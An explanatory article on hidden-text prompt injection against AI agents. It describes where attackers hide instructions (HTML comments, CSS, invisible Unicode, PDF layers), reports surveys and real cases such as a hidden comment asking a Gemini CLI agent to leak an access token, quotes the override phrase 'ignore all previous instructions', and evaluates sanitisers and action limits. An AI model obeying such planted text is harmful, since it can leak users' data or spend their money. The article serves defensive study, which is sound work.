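# Hidden-text prompt injection: limiting what AI agents read and what they can do

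## How an agent comes to obey text it was only meant to read

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model, in which text the model processes makes it depart from what its user or developer asked. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that work in a loop, reading inputs and calling tools to carry out a user's task. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as fetching a web page, sending an email or running a command. Agents read emails, web pages, documents and code repositories. Much of this is untrusted content, meaning that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered it. Some of it may be hidden text, which the model receives but a person looking at the same page or document cannot see.

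An agent that follows a planted instruction may send its user's correspondence to a stranger, because it has the tools to do so, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Developers train models to refuse such instructions, with some success. They can also reduce the amount of untrusted text that reaches the model and restrict what the model can do after reading it. These two defences don't depend on the model spotting the attack.

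### The agent loop

An email assistant might have two tools, one for reading the inbox and one for sending mail. When its user asks for a summary of the morning's unread messages, the assistant follows a cycle common to agents generally, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. It converts this prompt into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a piece of text, and the model generates more tokens in response. Those tokens spell out either a final answer or a request to call a tool.

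The assistant has not read any mail yet, so the model requests the inbox tool. The program runs the tool (the model itself runs nothing), appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now contains the full text of the unread messages. The model's context is everything it is given when it decides on its next step, and the decision depends on all of it. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool, which Bolin notes may be hundreds of tool calls later. Material in the context tends to stay there. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and later requests in the same conversation still include the earlier tool results. When the prompt grows too long, the program replaces it with a condensed version.

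Suppose one of the unread messages is from a stranger and asks the assistant to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to an outside address. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works through this scenario with an imaginary "Email-Bot". The stranger only sent an email. The inbox tool returned it, and the program appended it to the prompt, as it does with every tool result. On the next pass, the context contains both the user's request and the stranger's, and either can influence the next tool call.

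### Why the model has no firm line between instructions and data

The program does label the two requests differently. In the prompt format that OpenAI (2025) published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, every message opens with a special marker and a header that gives its role. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to rank the five roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the ranking as a "Chain of Command", in which each instruction has an authority level that the model is told to respect. The stranger's email would arrive under the lowest role, tool. But the labels sit in the same sequence as the text they label. In OpenAI's worked example, a question about the weather, the tool's result (sunny, 20 degrees) comes right after the model's own tool call in one continuous string, with only markers and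 a header in between. The markers are tokens like the rest, and the model learned in training to follow them, with no separate component to check that it does.

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs used to build commands in the database language SQL by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type a command into the box meant for a name. Engineers solved this with the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the typed value separately and the database engine never executes the value. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wanted language models to work the same way, with instructions in one parameter and data in another. His updates to the post note that one OpenAI model of the time already had separate fields for instruction and input, but it still followed instructions that arrived in the input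 field. By April 2023 Willison thought the fix "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the existing architecture.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why an agent can obey text it was only meant to read. A database engine processes commands and values separately, but a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Marking some of those tokens as data changes the prediction but doesn't make the model process them separately. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

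*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can internally treat text as the user's even when its tags mark it as tool output. The researchers trained simple classifiers (probes) to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role it assigns to a passage. They trained the probes on identical web text inside different role tags, so that only the tag could make a difference. Then they put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. If the tags determined the role, the probes should have detected almost no user text. Instead, across four open-weight models, the average probability of "user" was 76% to 88%, and that of "tool" was never above 20%. The researchers also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file while it summarised a web page. The success rate ranged from 2% when the planted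 command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly.

The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and a probe is an indirect measure, so these percentages may not hold for the largest commercial systems. Models also don't obey every stray instruction. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain injections in a web page succeeded in 26% of attempts against the smallest gpt-oss model and in 0% to 2% against the others. The reason for such refusals is disputed. A model might refuse because it identifies the text as coming from a web page, which would protect it against any wording, or because the request resembles attacks it met in training. Ye and colleagues argue for the second explanation, citing earlier work in which human testers who could keep revising their attempts broke models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

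Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model's architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) tests one such attempt by adding an unrelated instruction first to the "instruction" part of an input and then to the "data" part, over a set of 9,160 instruction-input pairs. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. A better score is useful because it means the model confuses the two less often, but it doesn't guarantee separation as a parameterised query does.

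### Direct and indirect injection

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when told to translate a sentence, would follow an instruction contained in the sentence. This is direct injection, in which the attacker is the person typing. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and plants text where the system is likely to retrieve it. The paper reported that the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user had open, and that instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who adds hidden text to a CV, telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

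Direct and indirect injection are not always easy to tell apart. Greshake and colleagues also describe users who copy a snippet from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the extra text that comes with it, so the victims enter the attack themselves. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) drops the distinction. It is still useful to a defender, because an assistant has to take its user's messages seriously but can often do without a stranger's email, or read only part of it. The hostile message in the inbox is an indirect injection.

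### Two points at which a defender can step in

The loop passes through ordinary software twice after the stranger's email arrives and before the private mail is sent. That software can intervene both times, however the model interprets the message.

After the program fetches the unread messages, it can still choose which ones to append to the prompt. In one of Meta's configurations, the assistant processes mail only from trusted senders, so the hostile message never enters the context. A measure that reduces the untrusted content reaching the model's context is called a reading limit. It can also let in part of a source. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, guidance for developers, recommends extracting only specific structured fields from outside material, such as a value from a fixed list, so that free text doesn't reach the model.

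The other point comes before the action runs. By then the model has read the hostile message, been deceived by it, and requested the sending tool with the stranger's address filled in. That request is only text until the program acts on it. Another of Meta's configurations lets the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or holds each draft until a person has checked it. This is an action limit, a measure enforced outside the model that reduces what the agent can do or send. It should apply to consequential actions, meaning those that change something outside the agent or disclose information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state a strict form of the principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They count the agent's own replies as consequential actions, since a link in an innocent-looking summary can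 carry private data to whoever runs the linked site.

An action limit has to be enforced outside the model. A standing instruction never to forward private mail doesn't qualify, because it is only more text in the same sequence as the stranger's sentence. Neither limit can replace the other, since they leave different gaps. A trusted friend may forward the hostile message past a limit on reading, and a fooled assistant that can't send mail can still write a false summary.

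### How researchers measure the attack and the defences

Much of the evidence on these defences comes from AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that runs agents in simulated applications: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each test case pairs a user task, such as counting the day's appointments, with an injection task, such as emailing a security code to the attacker. As the agent works on the user task, its tools return data that contains the attacker's text. AgentDojo pairs every user task in an application with every injection task for that application, which gave 629 cases in the original release. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) uses, has 949, and all the added cases are in the workspace.

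| Application | User tasks, 2024 | Injection tasks, 2024 | Cases, 2024 | Cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

When the agent has finished, fixed code inspects the state of the simulated application to check, for example, whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

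The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and researchers measure it with and without an attack. Under attack, the two rates need not add up to 100%, since an agent can fail at both tasks. Under some definitions, it can also succeed at both. *SecOPD* counts the user's task and the attacker's separately, so an agent that delivers the user's summary and also forwards the mail for the attacker succeeds at both, but Debenedetti and colleagues count a user task as solved under attack only if the attack had no side effects.

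An attack success rate means little without the utility figures beside it, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly safe. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), adding an injection detector to OpenAI's GPT-4o cut its utility under attack from about 61% to 32%. A low attack success rate can also result from incompetence. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weak models bungled the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo checks for this by also running the injection tasks on their own, as if the user had asked for them, to see whether the agent can carry them out. The 2024 scores are out of date (every model then solved less than 66% of the tasks with no attack present), but the environment is still in regular use. *The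 Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers.

Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite material that the user's task requires. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a case where the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the crucial details in the bill, so the agent fails even if it resists the injection. This makes utility under attack look worse than it is. AgentDojo also confines each attack to a single task. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that it therefore cannot test an instruction that an agent saves to its long-term memory and acts on in a later session.

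The choice of attack matters more than either fault. A static attack uses the same prepared wording against every defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or refined with knowledge of the defence it faces. Debenedetti and colleagues warned at the outset that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack. However, each attempt in adaptive testing requires running the agent through a whole task, so researchers tend to limit how much of it they do. *SecPO* (2026) runs its static attack on all the tasks in the four applications but its adaptive attacks on only 80 pairs, none of them from the banking suite. Its static and adaptive success rates therefore cover different sets of cases, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence.

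## Text that the agent sees and the person does not

The stranger's message to the email assistant openly asked it to forward private mail. A user who opened it would have seen the request and probably deleted the message. An attacker can avoid this by putting the request where the program that feeds the model will find it but the user won't.

An agent can see text that a person does not because the model and the person rarely receive the same version of a page or document. The person sees the rendered view, drawn by a browser or document viewer, while the model receives the extracted text, the characters a program pulls from the underlying file. Text is hidden when it appears in the extracted text but not in the rendered view.

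*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) demonstrates the mismatch with an algebra quiz. Two PDFs looked identical on the page, with five questions and an optional challenge, but one also had a sixth question that only software could find. Howard asked Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex for a worked answer sheet. When the file contained the sixth question, both solved it and noted that it wasn't part of the visible quiz. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the test doesn't show how often this happens.

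Nobody can tell from the extracted text alone whether a passage was hidden, because text is hidden only when the agent receives it and a person viewing the same file can't see it. That depends on both the software that displays the file and the software that passes text to the model. GitHub's website ignores most styling instructions in a project's introductory page, so a sentence can be visible there and invisible on another site that displays the same page. Text in HTTP headers, which a web server sends before the page itself, reaches the model only if the agent's program passes on the server's full response.

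### Where the text hides, and why extraction keeps it

The source code of a web page contains text that browsers never display. Programmers leave comments for each other. Site owners add metadata for machines, such as a summary for link previews or structured data in a format called JSON-LD, which might list a product and its price for search engines. An agent receives all of this if its program passes on the source. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a similar situation on GitHub, where contributors write in Markdown, a simple markup language that allows HTML comments. The website never displays the comments, but most agents receive the raw Markdown.

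Page authors can also hide body text with CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance. They can stop the text from displaying, shrink it to a pixel, make it transparent, cover it or place it far off-screen. Designers routinely hide text for legitimate reasons, for example in menus that open on a click. The hidden text stays in the document, so a program that collects the document's text without applying the CSS collects the hidden text too.

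Text in the background colour also survives plain-text extraction, which normally drops colour and size. A line of tiny white type on a white page therefore comes out looking like any other line.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters with no visible shape. One block of these mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation one for one, so an attacker can spell out a whole message in it. Another method uses two zero-width characters as the 0 and 1 of a binary code, which takes 96 invisible characters for a twelve-character message. Invisible characters are part of the text itself, so ordinary copying and extraction can preserve them. A program can't safely delete every zero-width character, because Persian, several Indian scripts and many emoji need some of them.

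The model still has to decode such a message. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models, all since superseded, trivia questions containing hidden instructions. With neither a hint nor a tool for running code, no model followed more than 1.1% of the instructions. With both, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. However, Graves put the hint in the system prompt, where an attacker who controls only a document would not normally be able to add one.

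A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page and text that software can extract separately, which lets people search the document, copy from it or have it read aloud. An attacker can hide text by using an invisible drawing mode, placing it outside the page boundary or putting it in a layer that the viewer doesn't display. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that a program that flattens a PDF into a plain string can discard the coordinates, drawing modes and font details that show the text was hidden.

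### How common it is

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. It added matching pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. An article about prompt injection can contain the same phrases as an attack, so two reviewers sorted the 31,206 matches, partly by hand and partly in groups. They confirmed 15,387 instances of injection on 11,722 pages. Of these instances, 12,075 came from the Common Crawl URLs, or about ten per million URLs. They were on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, since one site owner can repeat the same line on thousands of pages.

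About 70% of the 15,387 instances were in places that browsers don't display. The researchers call this category non-rendered HTML, but most of it (7,887 instances) was in HTTP headers, which many agents never receive. Another 4,608 instances were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers tried to load those pages in January 2026, 1,583 instances were gone and 86 were on pages they couldn't reach. Styling hid 2,703 of the remaining 2,939 instances, and the other 236 were visible.

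The count of concealed instances may be somewhat too high, because the researchers treated text as hidden if its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1. That is the minimum accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, and many people can read slightly fainter text. The overall total is more likely to be too low, because searching for known English phrases misses other languages and unusual wording. The choice of phrases also helps explain why 99% of the instances tried to replace the agent's task outright.

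Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text instead of particular phrases. They had first searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates they reviewed were false alarms, mostly ordinary English that happened to match or people discussing and testing prompt injection. Their main survey, from November 2026, covers 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed changes to code) and comments. It includes every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest come from an incomplete archive that starts in August 2025.

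Nakibly and Babo's software discarded routine markers from known bots, which left 4.9 million items that still contained an HTML comment. Two language models, one after the other, narrowed these to 13,141. The researchers then removed every item whose hidden text came entirely from a project's form template, because GitHub copies the template, including any comments, into each new issue or pull request. This removed 60% of the items. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 individually and kept 2,281, about 16 per million. They compare this with 13 per million on the web, but that figure includes the Censys and Shodan results. The rate on Common Crawl alone is about ten per million.

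All 2,281 were in HTML comments, because the researchers searched for no other carrier in issues, pull requests and comments. Their evidence about other carriers comes from READMEs, the introductory pages of projects. Among the two million most popular projects, 107 had READMEs with hidden text aimed at AI agents. The text was in HTML comments in 105 of them, in an element concealed with CSS in one, and in invisible Unicode characters in one. Invisible characters appeared in 1,777 READMEs, but almost all were there for harmless reasons, such as emoji or Persian spelling.

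So invisible Unicode is rare in text that project owners write, but outsiders may use it more often. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda lists zero-width characters among four frequent hiding techniques in hostile email.

Hidden text is far more common where a writer hopes to get past an automated screen. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a detector over 196,682 real CVs and flagged 2,030, about 1%. Their manual checks suggest that roughly one flag in seven was false. More than 90% of the flagged CVs hid no instructions, only material such as lists of skills or phrases copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were hiding such text in 2019, before screening with language models was common.

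| | Open web | GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items searched | 1.2 billion URLs | 142.7 million | 196,682 |
| What the search looked for | Known injection phrases | AI-directed text in HTML comments | Text invisible in the PDF |
| Found | 12,075 instances | 2,281 items | 2,030 CVs |
| Per million items | About 10 | About 16 | About 10,000 |
| Visible text included | Yes | No | No |

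### Who writes it, and what for

Few of the people who write hidden text for AI agents are trying to steal anything. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their instances by purpose, sometimes giving one instance several labels. In 4,093 instances, the writer told agents not to reuse personal or copyrighted material. In 3,096, the writer tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. In 1,521, the writer promoted a product, person or source, and in only 13 did the writer try to extract secrets.

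The largest group, 8,894 instances, was meant to disrupt the agent, usually by getting it to output junk such as random numbers. The researchers class these as offensive. But site operators wrote 78% of all the instances, and an operator might well see junk output as a defence against unwanted scraping.

In a scan of Common Crawl published in April 2026, Google found a similar mixture, including pranks, attempts to keep agents away, and requests from site owners for AI summaries to add useful context. Google found few malicious cases, and they showed little sophistication, though the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts.

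On GitHub, two-thirds of the findings (1,519) came from projects coordinating their own agents. An agent might claim a task in hidden text so that other agents don't take it. Another 374 steered what an AI wrote, and 43 of those were requests for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. A further 345 were defensive. They included requests that a contributor's agent leave alone the section meant for a human, and a few traps, such as an instruction to add robot emojis to a pull request's title. Only 43 were attacks, and 19 of those were attempts to obtain passwords, access tokens or other secrets.

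The wording of hidden text alone often doesn't show whether it is an attack. The second of the two language models labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and the human reviewers upheld only 32. Nakibly and Babo therefore define an attack by its victim. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking it. Anyone who can comment can imitate a project's hidden markers. The researchers found 47 markers in ten projects that recorded an approval or a bypassed check, though they saw no attacker copy one.

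### Two attacks from 2026

One of the 43 attacks was in the public project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, where an AI agent checks new bug reports for duplicates. In July 2026 someone filed a plausible report about a crash. In an HTML comment in the report, the attacker posed as a maintenance system, named the agent's real tool for running commands, and told the agent to copy the project's access token to where a later step of the automated process could leak it. The maintainers saw the crash report but not the comment. Nakibly and Babo recorded what the attacker posted but not whether the agent complied. The comment was still there on 10 November.

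*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes the other case. A website posed as documentation for a Python library and used search-engine tricks to attract agents looking for it. The attackers used off-screen text and JSON-LD to tell agents to resolve an error by buying a $3 licence key. Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam requested, so those payments may have come from earlier attacks.

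The site also showed its payment options openly to human visitors. The attackers were running the same fraud on people and AI agents, and they needed to hide only the version meant for agents.

### Cases that test the definition

Suppose a seller writes a product review that tells shopping assistants to recommend the seller's own brand. The review is a prompt injection if it makes an assistant depart from what the shopper asked, even though anyone who opens the page can read it. Software that removes only hidden text would let it through.

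Alt text is a description of an image, written by the page author for blind users. A browser normally shows the image, and a screen reader speaks the description. By the definition used here, alt text is hidden from sighted people, although its purpose is to make the page more accessible. Khodayari and colleagues also found injected instructions in alt attributes, so the fact that a description is hidden in alt text doesn't show whether it is honest.

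A footnote that nobody reads still counts as visible, because the definition depends on what a person looking at the page could see. It may work just as well as hidden text for an attacker. The boundary between visible and hidden text is not sharp, since type can shrink or fade gradually. Zhang and colleagues treated text smaller than about four points as suspicious, which is a reasonable threshold, although legibility doesn't change abruptly at that size.

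An instruction can also be visible and well meant. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins an article on prompt injection by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to read the text in its images. Most users would be glad if their agent complied, but a user who had asked for the text in those images would not.

### What an attacker gains by hiding

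A hidden instruction has no more authority over the model than a visible one. After plain-text extraction, a sentence produces the same tokens in the tool result whether it was white or black, so whatever leads a model to obey the visible version can also lead it to obey the hidden one. Graves's results for invisible Unicode suggest that hiding an instruction can even make the attack less effective. In the two surveys' own tests, most models ignored the planted instructions.

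Hiding the text helps the attacker because a person who might have noticed the attack can't see it. Of the 43 attacks on GitHub, 34 were still online with their hidden text intact in November 2026, and only one of the targeted projects had removed the item. Some maintainers had closed the issues, but agents can still read the hidden text in a closed issue. There is no comparable figure for visible attacks, so this doesn't prove that hiding the text kept the attacks online, but a maintainer has little reason to delete what looks like an ordinary bug report.

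Hiding instructions helps an attacker most when a person would otherwise read them. A maintainer who looks through every new issue would probably notice a visible request for the project's access token. But when a shopper asks an agent to summarize 400 reviews instead of reading them, visible instructions in a review are little more likely to be noticed than hidden ones.

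## Removing text that a person cannot see

A defender can keep hidden text from an agent by giving the model only what a person would see. This is the narrowest reading limit, since the agent still opens the same sources and loses only the concealed part of each. Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, require that a browser agent not reason over information its user can't perceive. An attacker can still plant an instruction on the page, but only where somebody might notice it.

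A sanitiser is a program or separate model that removes suspect material from content before the agent reads it. Some sanitisers judge what visible text means, but one that targets hidden text only has to check whether a person could see each passage.

### Deleting comments and metadata

The simplest sanitiser deletes the parts of a file that viewers never display, such as HTML comments, metadata and HTTP headers. It doesn't have to analyse wording or layout. Nakibly and Babo note that GitHub removes HTML comments from what users write before its Copilot cloud agent receives it.

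The same treatment would suit skill files, documents that describe a procedure for an agent to follow. *When Skills Lie* (2026) points out that a user who reviews a formatted skill file doesn't see its HTML comments, while the agent receives the raw file and treats it as high-priority instructions. Deleting the comments would give the user and the agent the same text.

Nakibly and Babo tested comment stripping by replaying the 43 attacks they had found on GitHub, without touching any live system. They gave a model the title and body of each item, once as raw Markdown and once with the HTML comments removed. They fetched 34 of the items from GitHub and rebuilt the other nine, which someone had since edited or deleted. A short system prompt gave the model the role of the kind of agent the attacker was targeting, such as one that labels new issues or reviews code. The model had four mock tools,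 for running a shell command, reading a file, adding labels and posting a comment. The researchers recorded each tool request but executed none. They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, for 430 runs in all.

Four of the five models never carried out a hidden instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, complied with eight of the 43 attacks (19%), seven of them fully and one in part. In one case it called the attacker's web address and printed details of the system it was running on. It complied with four of the eight attacks meant to forge an agent's verdict, four of the 19 meant to steal secrets, and none of the 16 meant to put the agent to some other use. Seven of its eight failures involved agents that sort new issues. Projects have good reason to use a small, fast model for that job, because the agent runs on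 every new issue.

No model complied once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost inevitable, because all 43 attacks were in those comments, and the researchers counted an action as compliance only if the same model didn't also take it on the version without comments. Deleting comments does remove these attacks, but the test did not cover text hidden in other ways.

Less predictably, removing the comments also let the models do more of their legitimate work. On the raw text, Opus returned no answer in 22 runs and Sonnet in 16, which blocked both the attack and the user's task. Without the comments, those numbers fell to six and four. The replay only approximated real deployments, since each model gave one response to each version and the system prompts resembled those that projects use but were not the same.

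### When plain text makes matters worse

Many programs go further than deleting comments and convert the page to plain text. This removes the comments and the styling but keeps the words that the styling was hiding.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, demonstrated this with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six planted instructions, one each in an HTML comment, an image's alt text, a block that the browser doesn't display, white text on a white background, a one-pixel element and a visible note to AI assistants. One instruction was to say that the £52 subscription was free. Text extraction removed the comment and the alt text, but left the other four instructions in as ordinary page text.

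Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways, including through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the agent answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted and did not act on them. It must have recognised them by their wording, since the extraction had removed all information about how the page displayed them. The test covered only one page and three questions, so it illustrates what extraction does but doesn't show how often agents resist such instructions.

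Khodayari and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale. They chose 100 distinct injected instructions from their web survey, each with the page it came from, and gave 13 models each page in four forms to summarise: plain text, HTML, the server's raw response including its headers, and a snapshot, which is a structured outline of the rendered page produced by browser-automation software. The researchers checked all 5,200 answers by hand to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

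| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed the most instructions in plain text, at 8.0%, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between HTML and plain text to the loss of markup. Without the tags that mark a sentence as part of a comment or an undisplayed block, it looks like part of the article.

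Some of the difference has other causes. HTML and raw responses are long, so many runs failed because the page didn't fit in the model's context. Excluding the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, but runs with small models failed most often, so the remaining runs are weighted towards models that were less susceptible to injection. The snapshot gives a fairer comparison because few of its runs failed. However, it is an outline of the rendered page and may omit an undisplayed instruction altogether, in which case the model never received the instruction.

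The models' only task was to write a summary, so the rates also don't show how often an agent with tools would act on a malicious instruction. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

A program that converts pages to plain text should therefore remove the hidden elements first, while it still has the styling that identifies them.

### Working out what the browser displays

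A sanitiser can find those elements by loading the page in a browser, letting it apply the CSS, and checking the resulting style of each piece of text. Lan and Kaul built a browser extension that blocks a page if it finds text that is almost transparent, has a font size near zero or lies off-screen. The check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on average.

On its own, the check stopped 89 of 678 test attacks, or 13%. Most of the attacks didn't depend on hidden text, so a visibility check was unlikely to stop them. But 240 used CSS to hide their text, and the check must have missed at least 151 of those. This may be partly because the prototype mainly checks opacity and font size, while some of the attacks placed text behind other elements. The check also caught none of the instructions that Lan and Kaul split into single-character elements.

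The choice of checks also matters on real websites. Khodayari and colleagues' survey used a fuller set of tests, covering contrast, clipping and overlapping elements as well as size and opacity. Of the instances hidden by styling, 2,397 had too little contrast with the background, 1,860 were covered by another element, and only 20 used transparency. Many used several methods at once. Lan and Kaul's prototype doesn't calculate contrast, so it would miss text hidden only by low contrast, the most common method.

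Even a complete set of tests applies only to the page the sanitiser loaded. A website can detect an automated browser and send it a different page from the one people receive.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, compared two kinds of cleaning on a system that answers questions by retrieving web pages and passing extracts to a model. The first, an HTML sanitiser, removes or neutralises hidden elements and risky attributes. The second, Unicode normalisation, converts unusual characters to standard forms and deletes invisible ones. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media and ran them through older open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The table gives the share of questions on which the model followed the planted instruction.

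| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | HTML sanitiser | Unicode normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden element | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| ARIA attribute | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |

Each method worked only on the kind of hiding place it targets, so a defender needs both. Neither did much against text hidden in ARIA attributes, which hold labels and descriptions for screen readers. Lan and Kaul leave these labels alone to avoid blocking accessible pages, so an attacker can still hide text there.

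About one attack in ten also still worked against the HTML sanitiser in the places it was designed to clean. Roughly half of the benchmark's pages were visible variants, which may account for many of these successes. In another test, on 2,350 real web pages, attacks with fixed wording succeeded against the sanitiser 12.0% of the time, and attacks with adaptive wording succeeded 15.8% of the time.

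### Removing invisible characters

Invisible characters seem easy to remove, because a program can identify each one by its number. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, cleans untrusted text in five steps. The first three replace control characters with a visible symbol, delete the characters that reverse the direction of text, and delete five common zero-width characters. The last two deal with visible tricks, such as a line that begins with "system:" to imitate a message from the developer.

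None of the five steps covers tag characters, a block of invisible characters that mirrors the Latin alphabet. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), researchers planted instructions in the descriptions that tools supply to an agent, then ran a sanitiser that searched for commands combined with suspicious keywords. Of the eight techniques they tried, it caught four, all of which used plain text. It missed an instruction spelled in tag characters because the instruction contained no readable keyword.

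Any fixed list of characters to remove may miss some invisible ones. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 Unicode control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file. It found 130 that were invisible in all three, though some of those may be visible in other software.

Deletion works very well when the list matches the characters an attacker used. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, inserted zero-width characters into documents and then removed them. This restored 97% of the documents byte for byte.

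The same study also tested ways to remove look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a", which attackers can use to get a word past a filter. Unicode's full list of look-alikes removed 98.0% of the substituted letters, while a hand-picked table of 47 pairs removed 61.8%. But applying the full list to unaltered human writing made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag it more often. The smaller table did not have this effect.

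Some languages and emoji need zero-width characters, so Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters instead of whole categories of characters. Tag characters have little legitimate use beyond a few flag emoji, so a cautious system could reject text that contains them anywhere else. A long run of zero-width characters is suspicious because ordinary spelling needs them only one at a time.

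### Comparing a document with its rendered page

A sanitiser that relies on a list of hiding methods will miss any method not on the list. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) avoids this by comparing the text in a file with the text visible on the page. It first searches a PDF or web page for passages that resemble known injections, such as "ignore all previous instructions". It then renders the area of the page that each passage occupies as an image and reads the text in that image with optical character recognition (OCR). If words in the file are missing from the image, the tool reports them as hidden.

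The comparison doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the words. Murray made 26 test documents using white text, tiny type, covered text, off-page text and other methods, and the tool found the hidden instruction in every one. One method used a custom font that drew every letter as a blank, which a check of colour and size alone would miss.

The tool also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, most of them CVs and research papers. The test favored the tool, because Murray had collected most of the documents by searching the web for typical injection phrases, and the tool starts by looking for similar phrases. It renders and compares only the passages that match, so it would probably do worse on unusual wording.

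The tool raised few false alarms. It flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, all wrongly, because OCR had misread foreign letters or very small type. It found no hidden prompts, although the conference's organisers had reported finding some in accepted papers. Authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

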